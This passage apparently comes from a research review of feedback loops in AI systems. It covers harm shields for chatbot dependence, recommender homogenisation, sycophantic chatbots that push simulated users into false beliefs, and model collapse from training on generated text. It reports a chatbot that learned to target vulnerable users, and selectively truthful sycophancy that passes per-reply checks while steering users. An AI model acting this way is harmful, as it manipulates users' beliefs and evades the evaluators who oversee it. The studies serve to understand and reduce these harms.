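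To enforce this one step at a time, the planner can track an allowance for how much harm it may still cause. When it chooses an action, it sets a new allowance for each possible next state. The action's harm plus the average of these new allowances must not exceed the current allowance. Each new allowance must also be large enough to cover the least harmful way of continuing from that state.

This permits bad single steps, and bad outcomes for some people, as long as the average is acceptable. A floor of 70% on average skill would let an assistant leave half its users at 80% and the other half at 60%. If the cost is 1 when a person comes to harm and 0 otherwise, the expected total is the probability of harm. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which learned to target the 2% of users who rewarded harmful encouragement, could stay within a 5% limit on that probability. A limit on a group's average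 delayed impact, like the one in the lending section, can likewise be met while some individuals in the group are harmed.

### Why beliefs and dependence are harder

The designer of a safe region needs to measure the state, model how outputs change it, and know how large outside influences can be. A budget can use a running total instead of measuring the state, and an average limit can use probabilities instead of the worst case, but both still require knowing how outputs affect the state.

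A floor on skill is the most realistic of these for an assistant, because a person can take a test without help. A chatbot can infer beliefs and emotional dependence only from what the user writes, which its own replies affect. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, users were apparently just disclosing less, but a shield that relied on expressed distress would have recorded this as an improvement.

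Replies also affect people differently, and a lost job, friends or a second chatbot can change the same beliefs. Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, but no comparable theorem limits how much a reply can affect someone who has already heard similar things elsewhere. There may also be no safe action. Refusing to answer delays a spreadsheet user, but it could hurt a lonely person who has come to rely on the replies. Somebody still has to decide which beliefs belong in the safe region, which is the problem Bob and Diana posed.

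### A shield for chatbot relationships

*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) nonetheless proposes a shield against emotional dependence on chatbots. It divides the user's relationship with the chatbot into five stages: the user treats it as a tool, attributes feelings to it, adapts to its social role, becomes attached to it, and finally replaces human relationships with it. Only the last stage counts as harm. The shield estimates the stage from the user's messages and chooses among five kinds of reply, from reinforcing companionship to redirecting the user towards other people.

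It allows a kind of reply only if that reply can begin a plan that satisfies

$$\min_{\theta}\ \Pr\nolimits_{\theta}\big[\text{no harmful stage over the next 8 turns}\big]\ \geq\ 1-\delta$$

where θ ranges over three models of how the user might respond and δ is the acceptable risk, such as 5%. A planner then picks the reply that keeps open the most safe and useful continuations.

The tests used simulated users instead of real people. Picano and Niyato took some of the simulation's numbers from research on real conversations, including an estimate that reinforcing replies make escalation 7.4 times as likely as neutral ones do. They assumed the basic rate of escalation because they found no published figure. The system learned to recognise each stage from 1,500 messages written by a language model. The researchers used 177 messages from real chatbot users only to check whether the system could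 read emotional cues.

Always giving the most immediately useful reply took 99.8% of simulated users to the harmful stage within 30 turns. With a 5% tolerance, a simple shield that picked the most useful allowed reply cut this share to 6.3%, and the planner cut it to 2.7% when it planned two replies ahead. A filter that checked only the latest message also cut it to 2.7%, with almost the same usefulness. Planning mattered more when protective replies worked less well. The planner still kept the share at 2.7%, while a filter that used the conversation history let it reach 17.8%.

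The simple shield exceeded 5% partly because its tolerance covers the next eight turns and resets every turn, much like Apple's daily budget. A system could plan a 5% risk now and none for the following seven turns, then make the same plan again next turn. If it did this every turn, it would pass every check but have a 79% chance of causing harm over 30 turns. The shield also ran out of allowed replies in 20.7% of turns, so its safe region included states where no reply was allowed. Even in this simplified world, its best estimate of the user's stage was wrong 45% of the time. Picano and Niyato acknowledge that they still need long-term data from real users to test how well their model fits.

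## Simulations of recommender systems and of chatbot conversations

A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an outcome, but not that the mechanism operates in the world. The researchers choose how the simulated people behave, and the outcome might not have appeared if they had chosen differently. Picano and Niyato, for instance, had to assume a rate of escalation, and their results depend partly on it. However, researchers can run the same simulated population thousands of times with and without the feedback loop, a comparison that is very hard to make with real users. They can therefore answer the questions about feedback and the baseline exactly, though only for the simulated world.

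### Learning from clicks the recommender caused

A click on a recommended video partly reflects how prominently the platform displayed it, as in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example. A recommender that retrains on clicks therefore learns partly from the effects of its own earlier recommendations. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop in communities of 100 users, with ten new items added each round.

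The users' preferences never change. Before choosing, each user knows on average 98% of an item's value to them. The user multiplies that known value by *n*^(−0.8), where *n* is the item's position in the list, and picks the item with the highest result. A user therefore prefers the tenth item to the first only if its known value is more than six times as high.

The researchers tested four common kinds of recommender, based on overall popularity, item attributes, friends' choices, and matrix factorisation, which infers a few hidden dimensions of taste from past choices. They added a random recommender and an ideal one that knew every user's true values. To measure *homogenisation*, they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two users both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. Two users with ten items each and five in common score 5/15, or one third.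 People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so the researchers measured how much the overlap exceeded that under ideal recommendations.

Recommenders trained only once made similar users slightly more alike than the ideal recommender did, but the excess then faded. When the recommenders were retrained in each of 90 rounds, all except the random one pushed users closer together than the ideal recommender did, and the excess kept growing with no matching gain in value to the users. Even randomly paired users became more alike. The users who got the least value, relative to what the ideal recommender would have given them, tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's.

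A standard accuracy test could easily miss this. Developers often hide some recorded clicks from a model and check whether it can predict them. But an earlier recommender influenced those clicks too, so the test favours models that resemble the earlier one, as Chaney and colleagues point out.

### Sameness without a loop

The ideal recommender is a demanding baseline because no platform knows everyone's true values, and a system can fall short of it for reasons unrelated to feedback. Comparing one-time training with repeated training doesn't isolate the effect of feedback either, because a retrained model also has more data and newer items to recommend.

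*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) uses a control that comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback. It compares an ordinary matrix-factorisation recommender with one that used the same algorithm but learned from ratings of randomly chosen items. Both made personalised recommendations, but only the ordinary one learned from data it had influenced.

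In an environment modelled on Chaney and colleagues' own, the recommender without feedback made users more alike than the ordinary one did, so feedback did not cause the homogenisation there and may have reduced it. In a second environment, built from real film ratings, feedback did increase homogenisation. Krauth and colleagues conclude that the algorithm's built-in tendencies and the amount of data can matter more than the feedback loop. For example, matrix factorisation describes every user with a few numbers, which can make people look more similar than they are even when the data are clean.

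They also developed a correction that reweights the data, much as ELF does with past lending outcomes. A rating counts more if the recommender was unlikely to show that item to that user, so the weighted data resemble what random recommendations would have produced. If the recommender never repeats an item, some items have no chance of appearing in a given round, so the correction fills those gaps with ratings from other rounds.

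The correction made predictions more accurate in both environments. It reduced homogenisation in the environment where feedback had caused it, but increased homogenisation in the one modelled on Chaney and colleagues' work. In their own preliminary trial, weighting had raised users' utility and reduced homogenisation, so the effect depends on details of the set-up. The guarantee behind the correction assumes that a person would rate an item the same way whenever it appeared, so the basic version can repair data that a recommender has skewed but doesn't account for changes in people's preferences.

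People can also narrow their own choices without a recommender. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, simulated users who each made 20 choices from 200 items without knowing how much they would enjoy them. Liking one item raised a user's expectations of similar ones, so users tended to settle in one region of the catalogue. Cautious users sometimes stayed in a region they had not enjoyed much because they knew what to expect there.

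In the simulation, recommendations showed users which items people in general valued. They widened each user's choices and left users better off, but also made users more alike. The recommender was given the general value of every item from the start and did not learn it from users' choices, so the added similarity came from shared information, not retraining.

Narrow choices weren't always a bad sign either. Among simulated users who had no recommendations and didn't mind risk, those with less variety tended to be better off, because they had found something they liked and stayed near it. Researchers who find narrowing on a real platform therefore need to know what the same people would have chosen without the recommender, and whether they would have preferred those choices.

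### More variety for each shopper, less for the market

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used data on about a million Amazon purchases by 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories. They used the first six months to set up the simulation, then simulated 24 more months and retrained the recommender every month. An adoption rate determines how often shoppers follow a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves. A rate of zero gives a baseline in which the recommender has no influence.

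As adoption rose, individual shoppers spread their purchases more evenly over the categories they bought from. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all shares are equal, fell by between 11% and 35%, depending on the recommender. But across all shoppers, most recommenders concentrated purchases on fewer categories, and collective diversity fell by up to 28%.

A recommender can spread each shopper's purchases more evenly across categories while concentrating total sales in one category. In an invented example, four shoppers with different favourite categories each make ten purchases, nine from their favourite and one of vitamins. A recommender then persuades each of them to switch four purchases from their favourite to vitamins. Every shopper now divides their purchases evenly between two categories, but vitamins have gone from 10% of all sales to 50%.

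Whether shoppers became more alike depended on the algorithm. At full adoption, the average overlap between shoppers rose by 110% under LightGCN, which passes information through the network of who bought what. It fell by 33% under NeuMF, which adds a neural network to matrix factorisation. LightGCN ended up recommending only the 20 most popular categories. NeuMF was the most accurate of the seven recommenders, and at full adoption it left collective diversity about the same as without recommendations.

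Barlacchi and colleagues leave the effect of retraining frequency to future work, so their comparison with zero adoption measures the recommender's overall influence, not the effect of feedback alone. At 80% adoption, similarity kept rising month after month under LightGCN, as expected from a feedback loop, but stayed flat under NeuMF. The researchers also didn't measure whether shoppers were better or worse off. If anyone clearly loses from this kind of concentration, it is sellers of less popular products.

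*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) explains why recommenders that rely on past consumption favour popular items. In its simulation, each of 1,000 users has a preferred genre, represented by a point on a line, and most of these points lie near the middle. Items near the middle become popular because most users' preferences are there. When a recommender reports how often people have consumed each item, it draws users with unusual tastes towards the middle, and their choices then add to the counts for those items. Users become more alike, while the average user's range of genres hardly changes.

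One alternative design compared an item's popularity only with that of other items in its genre. This greatly widened each user's range but still made users more similar to each other. Another design promoted good items from less common genres and increased variety both within and between users, which shows that recommendation doesn't have to cause homogenisation.

### Interests that grow with exposure

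In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the recommender changed what people chose but not what they liked. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues modeled exposure as changing what people like. A user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the user clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). For an item that reinforces interest, a click raises μ by a small step δ, and seeing the item without clicking lowers it by δ. At μ = 1 the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises by 0.46δ on average, and the average rise gets larger as interest grows. At μ = −1 interest falls by 0.46δ on average, and the average fall gets larger as interest declines. Chance will eventually move an indifferent user's interest up or down, and the feedback loop then pushes it further in that direction.

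Jiang and colleagues call interest *degenerate* if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They prove that it moves away permanently if its steps are limited in size and, once it is far enough out in either direction, it keeps drifting outwards at some minimum average speed. A weaker form of degeneracy, in which interest may keep coming back, requires much less. Interest that went up or down by the toss of a fair coin would qualify, so this weaker form is little evidence of a feedback loop.

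If exposure leads to boredom instead, interest stays within bounds. In a simple version of the model, each showing changes interest from μ to (1 + *k*)μ + *b*. With *k* = −0.1 and *b* = 0.1, interest settles at 1 wherever it starts. With *k* = 0.1 and *b* = −0.1, unless interest starts at exactly 1, its distance from 1 roughly doubles every seven showings. Whether interest settles or keeps moving away from 1 depends on the sign of *k*, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that designers typically don't know how real users' interests change.

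When feedback pushes a user's interests to extremes, the recommender affects how quickly this happens. In a simulation with 100 items, shown five at a time, every recommender except a random one quickly narrowed the user's top interests to the five items that reinforced interest most. A recommender given the user's exact current interests did this faster than two standard methods that had to learn them by trial and error. Following the rule "show people what interests them most" perfectly therefore sped up the narrowing. In the Amazon simulation, by contrast, the most accurate recommender preserved the most variety, so better prediction doesn't always reduce variety.

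A little randomness made the problem worse because it helped the perfectly informed recommender find items that reinforced interest even faster. More randomness slowed the process. The best remedies were to keep exploring at random and to add new items at a steady or increasing rate, which makes it possible to limit how often any one item appears. The model doesn't measure whether an extreme interest is bad for the person who has it, and some extreme interests, such as a devotion to chess, may make people happy.

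### A chatbot that never says anything false

Beliefs can escalate in much the same way. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user. Reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas during long chats prompted the study. It builds on the suggestion that constant agreement can turn a slight suspicion into a firm belief, citing *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu and colleagues, 2025) among others.

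The conversation concerns a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulated world they are safe, and the user starts out undecided, at 50% for each answer. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two views at random, with probabilities that match their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous voices that view 70% of the time.
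2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The chatbot makes one claim. With probability π, the *sycophancy rate*, it picks the claim that best supports the view the user has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of its two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot always picks its facts at random.

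The chatbot only supports whatever the user said last and isn't trying to lead the user to a particular belief. Chandra and colleagues varied the sycophancy rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They count a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user at any point becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer.

In the first version, a sycophantic chatbot can invent facts. An impartial chatbot very rarely caused a spiral, but even a sycophancy rate of 10% caused significantly more. At 100%, half of the users ended up convinced of the falsehood, because the chatbot amplified whichever view they favoured early on. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of what the user said, caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every rate above zero, so some of the harm came from the chatbot adapting its replies to the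 user's opinion.

The second version forbids false statements, so the sycophantic chatbot can only choose which of its two true facts to mention. A reviewer who checked each reply against the evidence would find no errors. This rule reduced the number of spirals, but they still became more common as the sycophancy rate rose, and the increase was already significant at a rate of 10%.

We can work out the reason from the model's parameters, though the paper doesn't include this calculation. A fact that points to danger is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if vaccines are dangerous (60% against 40%), so it multiplies the user's odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. A fact that points to safety divides those odds by 1.5. To be 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, the user needs odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130, an undecided user gets there after hearing 12 more misleading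 facts (true, but pointing to danger) than facts that point to safety.

An impartial chatbot supplies a misleading fact 40% of the time. A truthful chatbot with a sycophancy rate of 100% does so whenever the user voices the false view and at least one of the two facts supports it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6² = 64%. If the user voices the true view, the chatbot supplies a misleading fact only when it has nothing else, with a probability of 0.4² = 16%. For a user whose confidence in the falsehood is *q*, the overall probability is

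$$0.64\,q+0.16\,(1-q)=0.16+0.48\,q$$

This is more than half once *q* is above about 71%, and the average reply then pushes the user further towards the falsehood, even though most of the facts are evidence against it.

| Misleading minus accurate facts so far | Confidence in the falsehood | Next fact misleads: impartial | Next fact misleads: truthful sycophant | Ever reaches 99%: impartial | Ever reaches 99%: truthful sycophant |
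|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 23% | 40% | 27% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 40% | 0.8% | 15% |
| 3 | 77% | 40% | 53% | 2.6% | 57% |
| 6 | 92% | 40% | 60% | 8.8% | 88% |

The last two columns assume that the conversation can go on forever, so they are upper limits for one of 100 rounds.

The two chatbots give undecided users misleading facts equally often, so an evaluator who counted such facts in first replies to these users would find no difference. Yet conversations with the sycophantic chatbot are about 20 times as likely to end with the user confident in a false belief. The evaluator could detect the difference by comparing replies to users who voiced opposite views, because 64% of the sycophantic chatbot's facts would be misleading for one group and 16% for the other.

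The sycophantic chatbot also helps some users. Those who lean towards the truth hear fewer misleading facts from it than from an impartial chatbot and become sure of the right answer sooner. The simulated users therefore split into two confident groups, one right and one wrong.

Real chatbots aren't sycophantic all the time. As a rough guide, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that leading models had sycophancy rates of 50% to 70%. At these rates, the tipping point in the truthful version is higher, at about 92% confidence for a rate of 50% and 80% for a rate of 70%. Below a rate of about 42%, there is no tipping point, and the average reply always pulls the user towards the truth. Spirals are still more common at such low rates than with an impartial chatbot, because the pull towards the truth is weaker and an unlucky run of facts can carry the user further.

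In the model, the truthful but sycophantic chatbot meets all four conditions for harm through a feedback loop. It obeys the rule against falsehood, and the user's belief changes. The changed belief affects what the user says, which in turn affects which facts the chatbot picks. More users end up convinced of a falsehood than with an impartial chatbot.

### Warning the user

Chandra and colleagues then tested whether telling users about sycophancy helps. Their *informed* user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its claims, but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic. This user starts by treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely and learns about the chatbot and the vaccines at the same time.

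When the chatbot could invent facts, the warning made spirals much rarer, but at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50% they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At 60% and above they became less common again, because the chatbot agrees so often that the user notices and stops trusting it. The user's belief then tends to stay near 50%, so the user avoids the delusion but learns very little.

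Even with the warning and the rule against falsehood combined, spirals became more common as sycophancy increased, and the rise was significant from a sycophancy rate of 20%. The truthful chatbot misled informed users more often than the lying one did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect, and the model's results support this. When a user voices the false view, a truthful sycophant has to contradict them 36% of the time, in the cases where both of its facts point to the truth. It therefore looks more like an honest source than a lying sycophant, which can agree with the user every time.

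The researchers compare this to *Bayesian persuasion*, a result from economics. In it, a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge fully understands the prosecutor's strategy, because knowing that a source is selective doesn't reveal what it left out.

The two remedies make the risk small but don't eliminate it. By a general property of Bayesian updating, someone who starts at 50% confidence and correctly understands the chatbot's strategy can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the sycophancy rates they thought possible. The figure can be higher at particular rates. Chandra and colleagues argue that small risks matter at scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Their argument holds for any real risk of this size, but the model's percentages aren't estimates for real users.

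### Other sources, more facts and leaving the chat

Chandra and colleagues regard their rational user as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. But a person who ignored the chatbot completely would never spiral, so a stubborn user could be safer than a rational one who trusts it. The simulation also makes the important assumption that the user has no other source of information.

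If the user of a fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot also sees one randomly selected fact from another source, such as a doctor or a newspaper, for every reply, the tipping point rises from 71% to 92%. With two outside facts per reply, it disappears, because each outside fact favours the truth by 20 percentage points, while misleading replies outnumber accurate ones by only 28 points (64% against 36%) even when the user is certain of the falsehood. This protection depends on the user continuing to consult sources that don't simply agree with them.

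Other simplifications make the chatbot look safer than it might be. With only two facts to choose from, it often has none that supports the false view. If it had ten, it would find a true but misleading one 99.4% of the time, and the rule against falsehood would hardly restrict it. A chatbot that can search the web will often have many more than ten. The simulated user also fairly often voices the view they think less likely, which leads the chatbot to supply facts against the falsehood. A user who always voiced the view they thought more likely would pass the tipping point as soon as they leaned even slightly towards the falsehood.

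Real questions seldom have just two answers, and evidence varies in strength. One large medical trial could outweigh a dozen anecdotes, but a sycophantic chatbot could leave the trial out. The model also can't represent a belief that becomes more elaborate during a conversation, such as a theory that the user and the chatbot develop together.

Finally, nobody in the simulation can end the conversation. An undecided user needs at least 12 rounds to reach 99% confidence, so someone who asks one question and leaves isn't at risk of this kind of spiral. In longer conversations, the effect would depend on why people leave. If they quit when a chatbot contradicts them and stay when it agrees, the risk would be concentrated in the longest conversations. If they leave once they have made up their minds, fewer would reach 99%.

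### When the chatbot changes too

The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model follows the same strategy throughout. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that a real chatbot's behaviour also shifts during a conversation. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a user's suspicions influence what it writes next. If the reply confirms them, the user expresses them more strongly, which influences the chatbot again. The researchers call this *bidirectional belief amplification*. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

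They tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing the user and another playing the chatbot. The simulated users varied in how paranoid they were and talked about a worrying event at work. The chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Paranoia in the user's messages and paranoia in the chatbot's replies increased each other.

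This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because the researchers instructed the chatbot to adopt personas that imitate habits a long conversation might produce. The experiment doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot would develop those habits by itself. A language model playing a worried employee may also be easier to sway than a person. Dohnány and colleagues accept that simulated users reveal little about human thinking, and say that nobody knows how common this kind of amplification is.

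They expect the risk to be greatest for people with certain mental health conditions. People with psychosis, for example, tend to reach confident conclusions from very little evidence. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user who gave every fact twice its proper weight would need a surplus of only six misleading facts, instead of 12, to reach 99% confidence. Even with an impartial chatbot, the chance of ever reaching that level would rise from 0.8% to 8.8%. Dohnány and colleagues add that people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated, which encourages longer chatbot use. An isolated user would also have fewer of the outside facts that can remove the tipping point.

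## Experiments that train models on data earlier models produced

A feedback loop can also run through training data. People post a model's text and images on the web, or a company keeps its chat logs, and developers later train new models on this material. Rare words and unusual details can gradually disappear even if every text is acceptable and every new model fits its data well. Researchers call this kind of decline *model collapse*.

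The feedback loop is complete only if one model's outputs are used to train a second model, and the second model's outputs are used to train a third. Many studies cover only half of this loop, because they either measure how model outputs enter the training data or train a single model on those outputs.

### A bell curve that narrows

The simplest closed loop uses a model with only two numbers, the mean and variance of a bell curve. Start with a variance of 1, draw 100 samples, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 samples from that curve, and repeat. The standard fit sets the variance to the samples' average squared distance from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average each fit has 99% of the variance of the curve before it. After *t* generations, the expected variance is

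$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^t$$

which is about 13% of the original after 200 generations. The centre also drifts, because each fit inherits the last one's error and adds its own. By then it is typically 0.93 original standard deviations from where it started.

Each fit follows the rule "choose the curve that best fits the data", because no other bell curve makes its 100 samples more probable. Comparing each curve with the one before it wouldn't reveal much either, because the variance falls by only 1% on average and random variation of about 14% hides the change. With the original data as the baseline, the loop meets all four conditions for harm if somebody needs the lost variety.

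Statisticians often divide by 99 instead of 100 to correct the shrinkage. With this correction, the expected variance stays at 1 in every generation, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance in each run still tends to zero. A few runs with very wide curves keep the average at 1. After 200 generations, the median run has about 13% of the original variance with the correction and about 2% without it.

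Suresh and colleagues also studied a model that copies word frequencies from one corpus to the next. A word that appears once has a 37% chance of being absent from the next corpus of the same size, and it cannot return after that. By their formula, the chance of surviving ten generations is about 16% for a word that originally appeared once, 82% for one that appeared ten times, and nearly 100% for one that appeared a hundred times. Rare content therefore disappears faster than common content. For models that fit bell curves, collapse takes roughly as many generations as there are samples in each generation, which would be a very long time for a large dataset.

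### Replacing the old data

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), reports the best-known experiment with language models. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each 64-token block of the articles and had it generate the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on that dataset and continued for nine generations.

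When Shumailov and colleagues kept none of the original data, the models became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) interpreted the curves in an earlier version of the Shumailov paper as levelling off with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, performance fell only slightly.

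Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would hardly ever have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced text about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails, which any reader would notice. The earlier stage, when the model mostly loses rare content, is much harder to spot in a single text.

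### Keeping the old data

Replacing all the old data at every generation is an extreme assumption, because older web pages usually remain available. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacement with accumulation, which adds each generation's text to the existing data. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. For a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters, the loss on unseen stories (lower is better) started at 1.82. With replacement, it rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth, while with accumulation it had fallen to 1.74 by the fourth.

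They explain the difference with a proof for linear regression. Each generation adds the same amount of random error to the data it produces. With replacement, these errors pile up. With accumulation, generation *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the data, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/*i*². If *c* is the first model's error, the error after *n* generations is

$$E_{\text{replace}}=c\,n,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c$$

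If the dataset grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output, the error still rises without limit, though slowly.

| Generation | Data replaced | Replaced by ever larger datasets | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00*c* | 1.00*c* | 1.00*c* |
| 10 | 10.00*c* | 2.93*c* | 1.55*c* |
| 100 | 100.00*c* | 5.19*c* | 1.63*c* |

Accumulating data therefore limits the damage in this model, but the error still ends up 64% higher than it began. The language models improved instead, probably because a larger dataset also meant more training. In a test with a fifth of the stories, adding three generations of synthetic text lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, while training on the original stories three times lowered it to 1.99. This suggests that the synthetic text is a poor substitute for more training on the originals.

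Accumulation also failed to protect some rare details. In an experiment with images of faces, the error grew slowly even when the researchers kept all the old data, and the generated faces seemed to stop including glasses and accessories. The story experiment can't show how well accumulation protects the variety of human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories.

### When retraining amplifies bias

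A model can also exaggerate a pattern in its data and pass the exaggeration on to models trained on its output. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photos of female health workers in which nothing distinguishes doctors from nurses. If two thirds are nurses, a classifier that always answers "nurse" is right 67% of the time. One that answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time is right 56% of the time, but it preserves the proportion of nurses to doctors. Selecting for accuracy on each photo would therefore favor the first classifier, which would leave no one labeled as a doctor in the next dataset.

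They simulated a closed loop in which every round adds *m* examples with human labels and *k* with labels from the latest model. Suppose a model's outputs never differ from its training data by more than δ on some measure of bias, such as the share of people labelled female. Under their assumptions, the bias then never moves further from its original level than

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The limit is 5δ if models supply 80% of the new labels and 2δ if they supply half. The loop stays stable if people keep supplying new labels and if models reproduce the proportions in their data, a property Taori and Hashimoto call *consistent calibration*.

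One experiment used activities for which 60% to 80% of the labels in the data were female. The overall share was 70%, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds in which 80% of the labels came from models, that rate reached 97%. Feedback therefore added only 7 of the 27 percentage points, and an audit of the first model would have found the other 20.

Feedback was harder to notice in an image classifier trained on data in which half the pictures were dogs. Over 90 rounds, its accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points because it had more data, while the share of pictures it labelled as dogs rose by less than one point. Such a sequence of models could pass a rule of "deploy only if accuracy improves" even though the bias was growing.

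In experiments with text, the method of selecting words made a large difference. Sampling words roughly in proportion to their probabilities kept repetition fairly stable. Quotation marks, which were common in repetitive passages, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per text over 13 rounds. Beam search, which looks for the most probable text, raised them from 2.5 to 5.7. Shumailov and colleagues also used beam search, which may have made their collapse worse. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw losses rise under replacement even with ordinary sampling. When they made the sampling favour probable words more strongly, the loss reached 5.82 by the fourth generation, compared with 2.39 under ordinary sampling.

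### How much generated text is on the web

Those experiments used small models and simple rules for mixing data. To measure AI text on the real web, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages and corrected for the errors of AI-text detectors. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that AI had written or edited, and that the share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 27.5% on the least connected sites but 11.6% on the most central ones, so developers who favour well-linked sites would probably collect less of it. The study is evidence that AI text is spreading through the pages developers could train on, but it didn't test how that text affects later models.

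Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic forecasts of model collapse depend on unrealistic conditions, especially deleting all earlier data. They found eight definitions of the term across 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to an increase without limit, and these differences explain some of the disagreement. They still consider the loss of rare content a real threat.

Newer theory supports the view that total collapse is avoidable. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) study what happens when a bell curve is fitted to all the data so far, with no labels showing which samples are real. If the bell-curve example kept its first 100 real samples and pooled everything that came later, the expected variance would never fall below 98% of the original, compared with 13% if each new batch replaced the old data. If each batch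 includes any fixed share of new real data, the fitted curve converges to the true one.

Convergence can take a long time. It is as fast as possible if models generate less than half of each batch, but slower above that. At 90%, the equations imply that halving the squared error of the mean takes about 32 times as much data in the long run, instead of twice as much. The result assumes that the real distribution is a bell curve that never changes. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves a similar positive result for a broader class of models, but constructs artificial cases outside its assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly.

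*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this by proving that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. But it counts a lasting loss of accuracy as collapse, and its synthetic data come from a distribution that differs from the real one. By contrast, the generator in Turgeman and Tirer's model gets closer to the truth as real data arrive.

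At a more realistic scale, the type of synthetic text matters. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on newly generated "textbooks" gave notably worse results. The researchers trained only one generation on synthetic text, so their results don't rule out a slow decline over many generations. Average loss could also hide damage to rare content.

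### What filters keep and what they remove

Developers can try to remove generated text before training. If a share α of the data is real, and a detector wrongly discards a fraction *e*₁ of the real text and misses a fraction *e*₂ of the generated text, *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) gives the real share after filtering as

$$\tilde\alpha=\frac{\alpha(1-e_1)}{\alpha(1-e_1)+(1-\alpha)e_2}$$

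Suppose 76% of the text is real and the detector wrongly discards 5% of that real text. If it misses 20% of the generated text, filtering raises the real share to 94%. But one detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only about 15% of generated text in languages other than English. At that rate, filtering would raise the real share to 78%. The formula also assumes that the detector's mistakes are random. A detector that tends to mistake unusual human writing for AI text would remove the rare content that developers want to keep.

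An alternative is to keep only generated text that passes a quality check. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset worked much better than unverified synthetic data and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) found that filtering medical data for quality preserved more linguistic diversity than random mixing.

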